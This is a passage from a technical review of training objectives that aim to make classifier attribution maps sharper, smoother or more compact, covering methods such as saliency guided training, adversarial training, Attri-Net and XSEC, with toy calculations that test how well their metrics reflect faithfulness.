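Sharper maps also don't tend to be more accurate, at least when the classifier stays the same. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) measures compactness as the share of pixels that score at most 5% of the map's maximum. Integrated Gradients reached 84% but did poorly on the paper's tests of correctness. Relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network layer by layer, had the least compact maps, at 48%, but did well on correctness. The paper concludes that compactness and correctness are orthogonal.

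### Sharp, smooth and compact maps

People also call a map sharp when it has a crisp outline or looks tidy. These are different properties, and a loss can improve one while worsening another.

A map is smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar scores. An even grey map is perfectly smooth but not at all sharp. Boundary precision is how closely the edge of the highlighted region follows an object's outline, so measuring it requires an annotation. Three bright pixels in the middle of a bird make a sharp map that doesn't trace the bird's outline. Cohesion is whether the highlighted pixels lie together. The four sharpness measures above don't depend on position, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves them unchanged.

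Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a measure that does depend on position. They keep the fifth of the pixels with the largest magnitudes and join them with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects them all. Then they compute

$$\text{compactness} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{A_{hull}}} \cdot \frac{|V|}{L_T}$$

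where $A_{hull}$ is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pixels, $|V|$ is the number of pixels and $L_T$ is the length of the tree. They also multiply by a constant to get convenient numbers. The first factor is high when the pixels occupy a small area, and the second when each is close to its neighbours.

Four equally bright pixels on a 10 by 10 grid have an entropy of 2 bits whether they form a two-by-two block or sit in the four corners. The block has a hull of area 1 and a tree of length 3, which gives 1.33. The corner pixels have a hull of area 81 and a tree of length 27, which gives 0.016.

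On 250 photographs and a ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 265 and Integrated Gradients 116. Most of that gap comes from how widely the selected pixels were spread. Those of Integrated Gradients reached almost to the edges of the image, as expected if a fifth of the pixels always counts as important. Much of Grad-CAM's score comes from its coarse grid, typically 7 by 7, because enlarging a few cells to the size of a photograph produces large connected blobs whatever the network does. Another method scored higher on the ResNet than on other networks because an artefact of the ResNet's shortcut connections gathered the method's importance scores into isolated clusters.

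The measure's correlation with sparseness reached 0.85 for one method and network, but the two are different. The measure selects a fixed number of pixels and does not account for how much of the attribution they hold. Mesgari and colleagues state that it measures legibility and is entirely unrelated to faithfulness.

### Penalising the map directly

The simplest sharpness loss is the L1 norm of the map. It pulls every non-zero score towards zero with the same force, so small scores reach zero while large ones stay non-zero. A squared penalty pulls less as a score shrinks, so it tends to leave many small scores. But the L1 norm also falls when all the scores shrink by the same factor. Multiplying all the weights of the first toy model by 0.1 lowers the norm from 4 to 0.4 but doesn't change the entropy or the Gini index.

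A penalty based on the Gini index avoids this, because it divides by the total. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use one as an attribution prior, their term for a penalty that encodes what attributions should look like. They minimise

$$\Omega = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_j |\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{d \sum_i \bar\phi_i} = -2G(\bar\phi)$$

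where $\bar\phi_i$ is the average magnitude of feature $i$'s attribution over the dataset. For a dataset containing only the toy image, the penalty is −0.75 for the first model and −1.5 for the second.

The attributions come from expected gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over baselines drawn from the training data instead of relying on a single one. It also averages over random points on the path from each baseline to the input. During training, each step can use a rough estimate from very few samples because the errors average out over many steps.

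Minimising the penalty shifts attribution towards whichever feature already has the most. On the map (2,1,1,0), a small step that lowers the penalty raises the score of patch 1 and lowers those of patches 2 and 3. Patch 1 raises both logits equally, so the penalty moves A's attribution away from the two patches that distinguish A from B. Cross-entropy counteracts this, but the penalty, like others that use no annotations, would concentrate attribution on a watermark just as readily.

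Because the penalty uses maps averaged over the dataset, it can penalize a classifier whose individual maps are all sharp. Suppose four images are each divided into four patches, the object is in a different patch in each image, and the classifier's map highlights only that patch. Every map has the maximum Gini index of 0.75, but the four patches have equal averages, so the Gini index of the averaged map is 0. The penalty would push this classifier to rely on one fixed patch. It makes more sense for tabular data, such as medical records, where a column has the same meaning in every row and relying on fewer columns simplifies the whole model.

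*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) also trains with this prior and describes the sparser models as generalising better. One would hope for this from any penalty that removes irrelevant inputs. Better generalisation is evidence about the classifier's predictions, and it can occur without the maps becoming more faithful.

The same paper reports that training a ResNet-50 with expected gradients took 1.12 seconds per iteration with 32 baselines per image, compared with 0.0086 seconds for the paper's alternative. It also used 3.46 times as much memory as the alternative, which removes the bias terms from a ReLU network. Without those terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient stays constant along the line from a black image to the real one. Integrated Gradients, which normally requires many gradients, then equals the input times a single gradient.

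### Saliency guided training

A classifier can also learn to ignore the features that its map ranks lowest. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, do this in four steps for each batch:

1. Run the classifier on the input $x$ and compute the gradient of its output with respect to every feature.
2. Rank the features by gradient and replace the lowest-ranked share, often half or more. In images and time series, random values take their place. In text, each removed word becomes a copy of the last high-ranking word before it.
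3. Run the classifier on the masked input $\tilde{x}$.
4. Add to the cross-entropy the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs, and update the weights:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Setting λ = 1 worked in all the reported experiments. The map is used only to choose what to mask, so training needs no second derivatives. On CIFAR-10, however, the time per epoch rose from 24 to 75 seconds and the number of epochs from 118 to 124, which makes the whole run about 3.3 times as long. Memory use doubles.

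The toy model shows what the divergence does. Patch 4 has the lowest score for A's logit, namely zero. Blacking it out raises $p(A)$ from 0.731 to 0.881, because patch 4 is evidence for B, and the divergence is 0.083. Training can reduce that to zero by reducing B's weight on patch 4 to zero. The loss thus makes the masked features irrelevant, whether or not they were irrelevant before. (As written, the algorithm ranks gradients with their signs, so strong evidence against a class would be among the first to go, although the paper elsewhere treats large negative gradients as informative.)

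Accuracy hardly changed. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Dataset | Share masked | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Guided accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50% | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Photographs of 260 bird species | 50% | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Movie reviews | 60% | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| FEVER (checking claims against a text) | 80% | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 70% | 90.3 | 90.7 |

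The movie test set has only 200 reviews, so a gain of 0.9 points corresponds to fewer than two reviews. On ten synthetic time-series datasets, accuracy was 99% or 100% with either kind of training.

Ismail and colleagues tested faithfulness on images by deleting pixels from MNIST digits. They turned the highest-ranked pixels black, the digits' natural background colour, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve, where smaller is better, was 3,360 with ordinary training, 1,818 with guided training, and 2,259 after fine-tuning an already trained network with the new loss. They used only MNIST because they knew of no equally neutral replacement for pixels in their other images. But a network that relies on fewer pixels scores better on this test, and the guided network had also trained on masked images. For colour photographs, the evidence is cleaner-looking maps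 and plots in which most gradients lie near zero.

The metrics for text were comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). The figures below are for plain gradient maps, except the last column, which is for words chosen at random.

| | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, guided | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, guided | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
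| Movie reviews | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| FEVER | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

Guided training clearly improves both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on movie reviews. On the other two datasets, random words were more sufficient than the words the maps ranked highest, with or without guided training, so sufficiency cannot show an improvement in the maps there. Ismail and colleagues suspect that the shortened sentences disrupt the network. The gains in comprehensiveness on these two datasets are small.

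The time series experiments are closer to a test against known evidence, because the informative values are marked when the data are generated. The score is the precision or recall of the map's top-ranked values minus that of a random ranking. With Integrated Gradients, the precision score rose from 0.233 to 0.291 for a convolutional network and from 0.188 to 0.245 for a recurrent network with attention. For a plain recurrent network, it rose from −0.083 to −0.024, which is still worse than random.

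Guided training mostly made the transformers' scores worse. Precision fell for five of the six attribution methods, for instance from 0.069 to 0.023 with Gradient SHAP, and recall fell for four. According to the supplement, guided training improved the transformers' recall, but averaged over all ten datasets, recall rose for only two methods, by 0.002 and 0.001. Most large models today are transformers, so this is a serious gap in the evidence. The scores also rest on the assumption that a network uses every informative value. If a network reached 100% accuracy using only a few of those values, a faithful map of it would have low recall.

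### Why adversarial training sharpens gradients

Adversarial training was designed for security. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier give a wrong label, so one trains it on images altered in the worst possible way. If $\delta$ is the alteration and no pixel may change by more than ε, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon}\; L(x + \delta)$$

For small ε the loss is nearly linear in $\delta$, so $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The worst alteration moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which adds $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Adversarial training is therefore close to ordinary training with an L1 penalty on the gradient.

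In a linear model, we can see which features this removes. Suppose a feature is $s$ above its average in class A and $s$ below it in class B, and has weight $v$ in the difference between the logits. It contributes $|v|s$ to the correct answer, and the attack takes away $|v|\varepsilon$. If $s$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attack takes away more than the feature contributes, so its best weight is zero. Ordinary training would keep the feature, since many weak features add up.

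The L1 norm still measures total size, so the penalty need not favour the sharper of two models. In the toy models, the L1 norm of the loss gradient is 0.807 for the first and 1.883 for the second. With ε = 0.1, the cross-entropy after the worst alteration is 0.403 and 0.554, respectively. Adversarial training would therefore favour the first model, although the second has the sharper map. The second model reaches the same difference between its logits through two large weights whose effects oppose each other, and an attacker can exploit both. Experiments are needed to determine whether adversarial training sharpens the maps of real networks.

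Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, generalise the argument. If the attack pays a cost $h(\delta)$ instead of facing a fixed limit, the worst case adds

$$h^*(g) = \max_\delta \Big(\sum_i \delta_i g_i - h(\delta)\Big)$$

to the loss. One can choose the penalty $h^*$ first and work out the attack that produces it. Limiting the size of the change in each patch, for example, penalises the gradient patch by patch, so that whole patches drop out and the rest of the map holds together. Another choice gives the elastic net, which is an L1 penalty plus a squared one. Its purpose is to keep the pattern of zeros from changing with small changes in the training data.

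The classifier was an EfficientNet trained on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. DiffROAR, a relative of remove-and-retrain, compares the accuracy of networks retrained without the lowest-ranked pixels to that of networks retrained without the highest-ranked ones, and a larger difference is better.

| Training | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
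| Ordinary | 46.5 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| L1, ε = 0.01 | 56.7 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| L1, ε = 0.05 | 62.0 | 2.12 | 84.1 |
| L1, ε = 0.10 | 65.5 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Patches, ε = 0.10 | 50.1 | 2.57 | 86.8 |
| Patches, ε = 1.00 | 52.7 | 0.40 | 83.8 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.4 | 3.24 | 87.7 |

Adversarial training makes the maps sharper, and a little of it also improves DiffROAR. But as ε rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the L1 version gains nine points on the Gini index and loses most of its advantage on DiffROAR. The strongest patch version is sharper than the ordinary network but scores far worse on DiffROAR. The sharpest maps don't score best, which suggests that sharpness is not what makes the maps more informative.

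Gong and colleagues argue that their method gains sharpness without losing fidelity. In their example, deleting the small scores from an ordinary network's gradient map raises its Gini index from 41.6% to 71.5% but cuts its score on a deletion test to 17% of the original. The adversarially trained network's map has a Gini index of 70.0% and a fidelity of 100%. However, fidelity is measured relative to the plain gradient of the same network, and this map is that gradient, so it scores 100% automatically, as the ordinary network's untrimmed map does. The comparison is good evidence against trimming maps after training, but it doesn't show whether the new network's gradient is a better guide to that network's behaviour.

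They also tried the alternative of adding the gradient penalty directly to the loss. The maps they show from this remained unstructured, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. The two methods are nearly equivalent in theory for small ε, so the approximation is little help in predicting which one will work in a deep network.

### Sharper maps that are less stable

Stability can mean at least two things. A map is stable on the input side if it changes little when the image changes a little. On the output side, the question is how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, find that adversarial training improves the first and harms the second. Their measure of the second, relative output stability, is

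$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|(\phi(x) - \phi(x'))\,/\,\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\; \varepsilon_{min}\big)}$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted label, $z$ is the vector of logits, and $\varepsilon_{min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower is better, despite the name.

As a remedy they add a smoothing block after the first block of the network. It blurs each channel with a Gaussian filter, recombines the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the unblurred features. They motivate it with a single-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. Between two nearby images the gradient changes by at most

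$$\max|H''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

so a function that bends less has a steadier map. The blur is meant to reduce the bending in a deep network, which the calculation doesn't cover.

The figures are for plain gradient maps. ROAD is a deletion test that replaces pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours to keep the images more natural. Higher scores are better.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
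|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST: ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST: ROAD | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10: Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10: ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette: Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette: ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

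Smoothing undoes about two thirds of the damage on Fashion-MNIST, more on ImageNette and almost none on CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper reports the smoothed network's score as 4.36 in the main results but 4.16 in a later comparison of filters. The ordinary network scored 4.25, so one value indicates a partial recovery and the other a full one.

Some of the damage may come from the formula. Adversarial training makes a network's logits steadier, which shrinks the denominator. If the map's relative change halves from 0.2 to 0.1 while the logits' change falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the ratio still rises from 2 to 2.5. The numerator divides each change by the original score, so the many near-zero scores in a sharp map can dominate it. A sharper map could therefore get a worse value even if it is just as steady on the features that matter.

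The ROAD scores provide little evidence that sharper maps are more faithful. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gini index rose by 0.20 while the ROAD score fell by 0.01. Accuracy on unaltered images dropped by about ten points on the two smaller datasets and by 25 on ImageNette. All the measures of the maps use only images that every network labelled correctly, so they exclude maps for images that the adversarially trained networks got wrong.

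Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students used a five-point scale to rate whether each map gave enough information. The average rating was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarial one and 3.33 with smoothing. Some participants said the adversarial maps were sharper but incomplete, missing structure around the object. The study measures plausibility, since the students could not check what the networks used.

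### Smoothness and the gap between map and model

Blurring a map after training makes it easier to read and less true to the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, set out to measure both effects on one scale. By complexity they mean roughness. They break a map down into spatial frequencies, from broad gradations to pixel-by-pixel flicker, and take the average frequency, weighted by the strength $S(\omega)$ of each one:

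$$\text{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Many attribution methods in effect take the gradient of a smoother stand-in for the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the stand-in's gradient and the network's, summed over the data. The stand-in is usually unavailable, so they estimate the gap by the difference in EF between the method's map and the plain gradient.

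On a small convolutional network with ReLU units, the plain gradient had an EF of 0.390 (in the paper's units) and a gap of zero. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, lowered the EF to 0.286 but raised the gap to 0.104. Grad-CAM showed a similar trade-off, with an EF of 0.293 and a gap of 0.097.

They then changed the network. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, and the jumps make the gradient rough. They replaced it with

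$$\text{SoftPlus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

whose slope rises gradually, and which approaches the ReLU as β grows. A network trained with β = 0.9 had a plain gradient with an EF of 0.202, smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and again a gap of zero.

The gap is again zero by definition, because it is measured against the plain gradient. The experiment does show that much of the roughness comes from the network's design and can be removed before anyone computes a map. It doesn't show the loss in accuracy, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy to keep the networks comparable. The estimated gap is also a weak test of faithfulness. Turning a map upside down leaves its frequencies unchanged, so the estimated gap would be zero for a map that highlights the wrong end of the image.

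The trade-off doesn't apply to sharpness in any simple way. The sharpest possible map is a single bright pixel, which is rough because it contains all frequencies equally. Blurring it lowers both its EF and its sharpness.

### When the evidence is spread out

All of these methods assume that the evidence is, or should be, in a few places. A colour cast is an exception. For example, each pixel in a 100-pixel image might be 0.05 brighter than average in class A and 0.05 darker in class B, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each pixel. The best classifier averages all the pixels, so a faithful map of it is uniform. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that average fewer pixels.

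| Pixels used | Entropy of the map (bits) | Gini index | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.64 | 0 | over 99.99 |
| 25 | 4.64 | 0.75 | 99.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 69.1 |

A strong sharpness loss would lower accuracy by 30 points. A moderate one is more misleading, because it could concentrate the map on 25 pixels while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The map would be faithful to the resulting classifier, but the choice of pixels is arbitrary, and anyone who looked at the map would search that part of the image for an object that isn't there.

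Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 would stop the classifier from using the cast. Darkening every pixel of a class A image by 0.1 produces exactly the cast of class B, so a classifier that relies on the cast cannot withstand the attack. This would help if the cast were a shortcut, as it was in some of the tests by Dembinsky and colleagues, but in a photograph of a patient with jaundice, the yellow tint is a symptom that the classifier should be able to use.

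Texture behaves differently because it repeats. If all four patches of the toy image show a zebra's stripes, weights of (1,1,1,1) and (4,0,0,0) both give a logit of 4, but the entropy of the map is 2 bits with the first set of weights and 0 with the second. Concentrating on one patch does not reduce accuracy on intact images. When a tree hides patch 1, however, the logit is still 3 with equal weights but drops to 0 with all the weight on that patch.

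Gong and colleagues observed a milder loss of secondary evidence in trained networks. Their synthetic images had one region showing the object's location and another distinguishing the classes. The L1 version of adversarial training raised the maps' recall of the distinguishing region from 44% to 65%. But when the scoring also required the maps to pick out the object's location as a separate, weaker level of evidence, the same training lowered recall from 9.9% to 6.4%. They attribute this drop to lower scores in the location region.

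## Combining the three terms

A loss that rewards only one of the three properties has a trivial solution. A mask that keeps the whole image is complete in the coverage sense. If sharpness is measured by area, an empty mask scores best. Entropy and the Gini index are undefined for an empty map, but a single bright pixel anywhere gets a perfect score on both. Maps for two classes are separate if one highlights the sky and the other the grass, regardless of what the classifier uses. Training therefore usually combines several terms, and the outcome depends on their weights.

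### A mask for the four-patch image

The first toy model shows how coverage and sharpness compete. Patches 2 and 3 favour A over B, patch 4 favours B, and patch 1 raises both logits equally. The classifier is fixed, removed patches turn black, and the mask should minimise

$$-\ln p(A \mid \text{kept}) + p(A \mid \text{rest}) + \lambda \cdot (\text{patches kept})$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the kept part, the second is the coverage term, and the last penalises area.

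| Patches kept | Cross-entropy, kept part | $p(A)$, rest | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.313 | 0.500 | 0.813 | 1.613 | 2.813 | 3.613 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.127 | 0.269 | 0.396 | 0.996 | 1.896 | 2.496 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.127 | 0.269 | 0.396 | 0.796 | 1.396 | 1.796 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.500 | 0.813 | 1.013 | 1.313 | 1.513 |
| None | 0.693 | 0.731 | 1.424 | 1.424 | 1.424 | 1.424 |

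With λ = 0, leaving out patch 1 does not lower the loss. With any small positive λ, the best mask leaves it out, as a sharpness term is meant to ensure, and keeps patches 2 and 3 until λ reaches about 0.42. From there to about 0.61, the best mask keeps only one of them. On that single patch $p(A)$ is 0.731, the same as on the whole image, so checking the prediction would not reveal that half the evidence for A is missing. Above about 0.61, the best mask is empty.

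Without the coverage term, the two thresholds fall to 0.19 and 0.38, so at λ = 0.3 the second patch stays in the mask only if the coverage term is included. The thresholds also depend on how confident the classifier is. Doubling all its weights moves them to 0.49 and 0.95, so λ = 0.7 gives an empty mask for the original classifier and a one-patch mask for the one with doubled weights.

This example doesn't need a separation term. For class B, the same objective keeps only patch 4 (for λ below 0.53), and the masks for A and B are disjoint because patch 1 cancels in the softmax. But medical classifiers often make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, with $p(A) = 1/(1+e^{-z_A})$. With the same weights and λ = 0.1, the best mask for A then keeps patches 1, 2 and 3, and the best mask for B keeps patches 1 and 4.

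If we also add a penalty μ for each patch that both masks keep, then once μ exceeds 0.39, the total is lowest when patch 1 is removed from A's mask and kept in B's. Patch 1 supplies half of A's logit and supports both classes equally. It is removed from A's mask only because A has two other supporting patches and B has one other.

### Attri-Net: adding the terms one at a time

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, train a chest X-ray classifier called Attri-Net with terms that correspond roughly to the three properties. For each disease, a generator network produces a map of changes that should make the X-ray look as if the disease were absent. A logistic regression (a linear model with a yes-or-no output) then predicts the disease from a shrunken copy of the map alone. The generator's loss has four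 terms:

- The classification loss is the cross-entropy of that prediction.
- The adversarial loss comes from another network, which learns to tell the altered X-rays from real ones without the disease. It works as a coverage term, because any sign of the disease that the map misses could give the altered image away.
- The sparsity loss is the L1 norm of the map, and it counts double on X-rays without the disease.
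- The centre loss pulls each map towards one of two learned average maps, one for X-rays with the disease and one for X-rays without it.

Sun and colleagues judge the maps by class sensitivity. They arrange four X-rays, only one of which shows the disease, in a grid and compute the share of the total attribution that falls on that one. A score of 1 is perfect, and maps that don't distinguish the X-rays at all score 0.25. They measure classification by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with the disease scores higher than a random one without it.

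A later version, *Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024), repeats the experiment on another dataset and adds a fifth loss, guidance from regions that experts marked. It also reports disease sensitivity, the relevance mass inside the marked regions. Each row of the table adds one term.

| Loss terms | VinDr-CXR: AUC | VinDr-CXR: class sensitivity | ChestX-ray8: AUC | ChestX-ray8: class sensitivity | ChestX-ray8: disease sensitivity |
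|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.934 | 0.252 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.200 |
| + adversarial | 0.944 | 0.160 | 0.765 | 0.665 | 0.211 |
| + sparsity | 0.940 | 0.526 | 0.778 | 0.954 | 0.178 |
| + centre | 0.941 | 0.551 | 0.779 | 0.951 | 0.158 |
| + guidance | – | – | 0.774 | 0.965 | 0.327 |

On VinDr-CXR, the AUC barely changed, while the highest class sensitivity was more than three times the lowest. The adversarial loss gave the best AUC but lowered class sensitivity below 0.25, so the maps were stronger on X-rays without the disease. One likely reason is that this loss uses only X-rays with the disease and doesn't limit the maps of the others. The sparsity loss produced most of the recovery in class sensitivity. But it shrinks the maps of disease-free X-rays twice as hard as the rest, which directly raises class sensitivity, so the gain is close to scoring the loss on its own objective.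 The centre loss added only 0.025 to class sensitivity.

On ChestX-ray8, the adversarial loss raised class sensitivity instead of lowering it. The dataset may not be the only cause, because the later version also scores a different map, in which the changes are multiplied by the logistic regression's weights. A term's apparent effect in one ablation may therefore not carry over to another. When the sparsity and centre losses were added, disease sensitivity fell from 0.211 to 0.158. The maps distinguished sick from healthy better, but less of their attribution fell where the experts saw the disease.

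Class sensitivity compares maps for one disease across X-rays. Despite its name, it doesn't measure separation between classes on one image, so maps for two diseases could highlight the same region whenever those diseases are present and still score well.

Combining the annotation-free terms also did not remove a shortcut. Sun and colleagues stamped a line of text on half the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The learned average map for that disease then displayed the text, and the map's strongest tenth of pixels covered 74.7% of the text. With guidance towards the centre of the image, this coverage fell to 0.2%.

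### Masks that keep nothing and masks that keep everything

Trained networks also reach the trivial solutions. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, encountered the empty mask with XSEC, a classifier for data such as 38 measurements of a possible phishing site. XSEC learns ten prototypes per class, which are points in an internal feature space that represent typical patterns. Each prototype has its own mask over the input features, and this mask is the same for every input. The network encodes the masked input, measures how close the encoding is to the prototype, and computes the class scores from these similarities.

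The training loss adds four terms to cross-entropy. The sparsity loss equals the average number of features a mask selects when all mask values are 0 or 1, and the binary loss is zero when the values meet that condition. The cluster loss pulls each input towards a prototype of its class. The similarity loss sums the cosines between all pairs of masks. It is a kind of separation term, although it also separates masks within a class.

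When Shreekumar and colleagues removed the similarity loss, all the masks and importance scores for the phishing data became zero. They explain that a mask of zeros minimises both the sparsity loss and the binary loss, and that without the similarity loss nothing discourages identical masks. They also left this version out of a test that transplants the highlighted features into an example of another class, because the network predicted only one class.

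The weights suggest how strong this pull is. On the phishing data, cross-entropy has a weight of 3.5 and sparsity a weight of 5. A network that sees nothing and gives each of the two classes a probability of one half pays 3.5 × 0.693 = 2.43. Masks that select a single feature each pay 5 for sparsity alone, so on these two terms the empty masks win, just as they do in the toy example above λ = 0.61. The similarity loss works against this because cosines don't fall when masks fade. Twenty masks with the same pattern form 190 pairs and pay 0.5 × 190 = 95 however faint they are, so training has to make them differ. (Masks that differ may still fade, so the formula doesn't rule out a collapse.)

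The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. When only the number of prototypes per class was changed, from ten to three, XSEC labelled every PDF file as malware, which Shreekumar and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity. But the similarity loss is a sum over pairs of masks, and six masks form only 15 pairs, so using fewer prototypes also removed more than nine tenths of the loss's influence. The collapse could therefore have the same cause as in the ablation.

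The opposite failure, a mask that keeps everything, appears in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a mask generator and a classifier together on photographs and medical scans. They fill the hidden areas with noise that has the image's own mean and spread, and the classifier has to label both the masked and the intact image. The loss is an equally weighted sum of five terms: a cross-entropy for each image, a smoothness loss, a consistency loss that keeps the classifier's internal features similar for both images, and a sparsity loss.

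The sparsity loss compares the distribution of the mask's values with a target in which most values lie near 0 or 1 and the average is 0.29. It therefore penalises a mask that keeps too little or too much, which rules out the empty mask. Formby and colleagues tested the terms on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

| Loss terms | Accuracy, intact image (%) | Accuracy, masked image (%) | Insertion score (%) |
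|---|---|---|---|
| Both cross-entropies only | 75.00 | 75.03 | 27.81 |
| All except sparsity | 74.92 | 74.92 | 27.35 |
| All except smoothness | 74.60 | 67.33 | 58.88 |
| All except consistency | 72.98 | 65.26 | 59.16 |
| All except cross-entropy on the masked image | 72.63 | 61.26 | 58.61 |
| All five | 73.81 | 67.19 | 61.06 |

Without the sparsity loss, the masks turned almost uniformly white and the two accuracies became identical. A white mask gives the pixels no meaningful order, so having a ranking at all accounts for much of the rise in the insertion score from 27 to 61. Formby and colleagues write that the smoothness loss improves both the masks and prediction, but in their results both accuracies are slightly higher without it.

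On the medical scans, masking lowered accuracy relative to an ordinary classifier by 0.7 points for lung CT, 2.1 for brain MRI and 0.6 for abdominal ultrasound. The ultrasound masks were not very selective. These scans have large black borders, and hiding them met much of the sparsity target, so the masks often kept the central part of the scan. No term penalises evidence in the hidden part, so Formby and colleagues claim only that the kept regions are sufficient for the prediction.

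### Choosing the weights

A common approach is to give the terms comparable magnitudes, as Ross and colleagues recommended for a single penalty. Attri-Net's weights are 100 for classification and sparsity, 1 for the adversarial loss and 0.01 for the centre loss, which Sun and colleagues say they chose to balance the losses. In the toy example, the λ this rule gives depends on how much of the image the mask keeps. With the whole image kept, the area term equals the other two when λ = 0.20, which leads to the correct mask. With one patch kept, they are equal when λ = 0.81, which leads to the empty mask. The size of a loss is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's weights, because training follows gradients and a large loss can have a small gradient.

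Equal weights aren't neutral either. Whether a formula sums or averages over pixels, masks or pairs can change a term's influence a hundredfold.

A warm-up starts the explanation terms at a low weight and raises it as the classifier learns. This could help because early in training the toy model's classifier weights might be a tenth of their final size, and the empty mask then gives the lowest loss for any λ above 0.074. A constant λ of 0.3, which suits the finished classifier, would hide every patch at the start, and a classifier trained only on blank images can't learn which patches matter. But with a warm-up the result depends on the timing as well as the final weight, and the classifier may already rely on a shortcut by the time the penalty takes effect. The papers on Attri-Net, XSEC and noise masking report fixed weights, so their ablations don't show how much a schedule would matter.

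XSEC instead trains in two phases. After joint training, Shreekumar and colleagues freeze the masks and retrain only the last layer, mostly for accuracy. The final accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the network classified while the explanation terms were still active.

A fixed limit can also replace a weight. Sarpong and Commey describe extremal perturbations, a method that avoids sensitivity to λ by searching for the best mask of a given area. In the toy example, an area of two patches gives the correct mask, but one patch leaves out evidence and three include patch 1. COMET's area threshold has the same problem. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds its training targets by adding image regions until the classifier's score for the predicted class reaches 0.7. On the toy image, that search would stop after one patch, at 0.731, and miss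 the other patch of evidence.

The model selected on validation data depends on the metric used. Sun and colleagues keep the version of the later Attri-Net with the highest validation AUC, which takes no account of the maps. In the VinDr-CXR ablation, the combination with the highest AUC has the lowest class sensitivity, so choosing between combinations by AUC could well pick the worst maps. Shreekumar and colleagues first tune XSEC for accuracy, then adjust the loss weights for fidelity and sparsity while keeping accuracy comparable. The chosen sparsity weight ranges from 3.5 to 15 across their five datasets. This procedure takes the maps into account, but a fidelity test that helped choose the weights is no longer independent evidence that the maps are faithful, and a different kind of test would be more convincing.

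Tuning each term separately takes less compute but doesn't account for how the terms interact. Dembinsky and colleagues combined four individually tuned terms without a joint search, and the results suggested that the terms interfered with one another.

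## Whether better-looking maps must be more faithful

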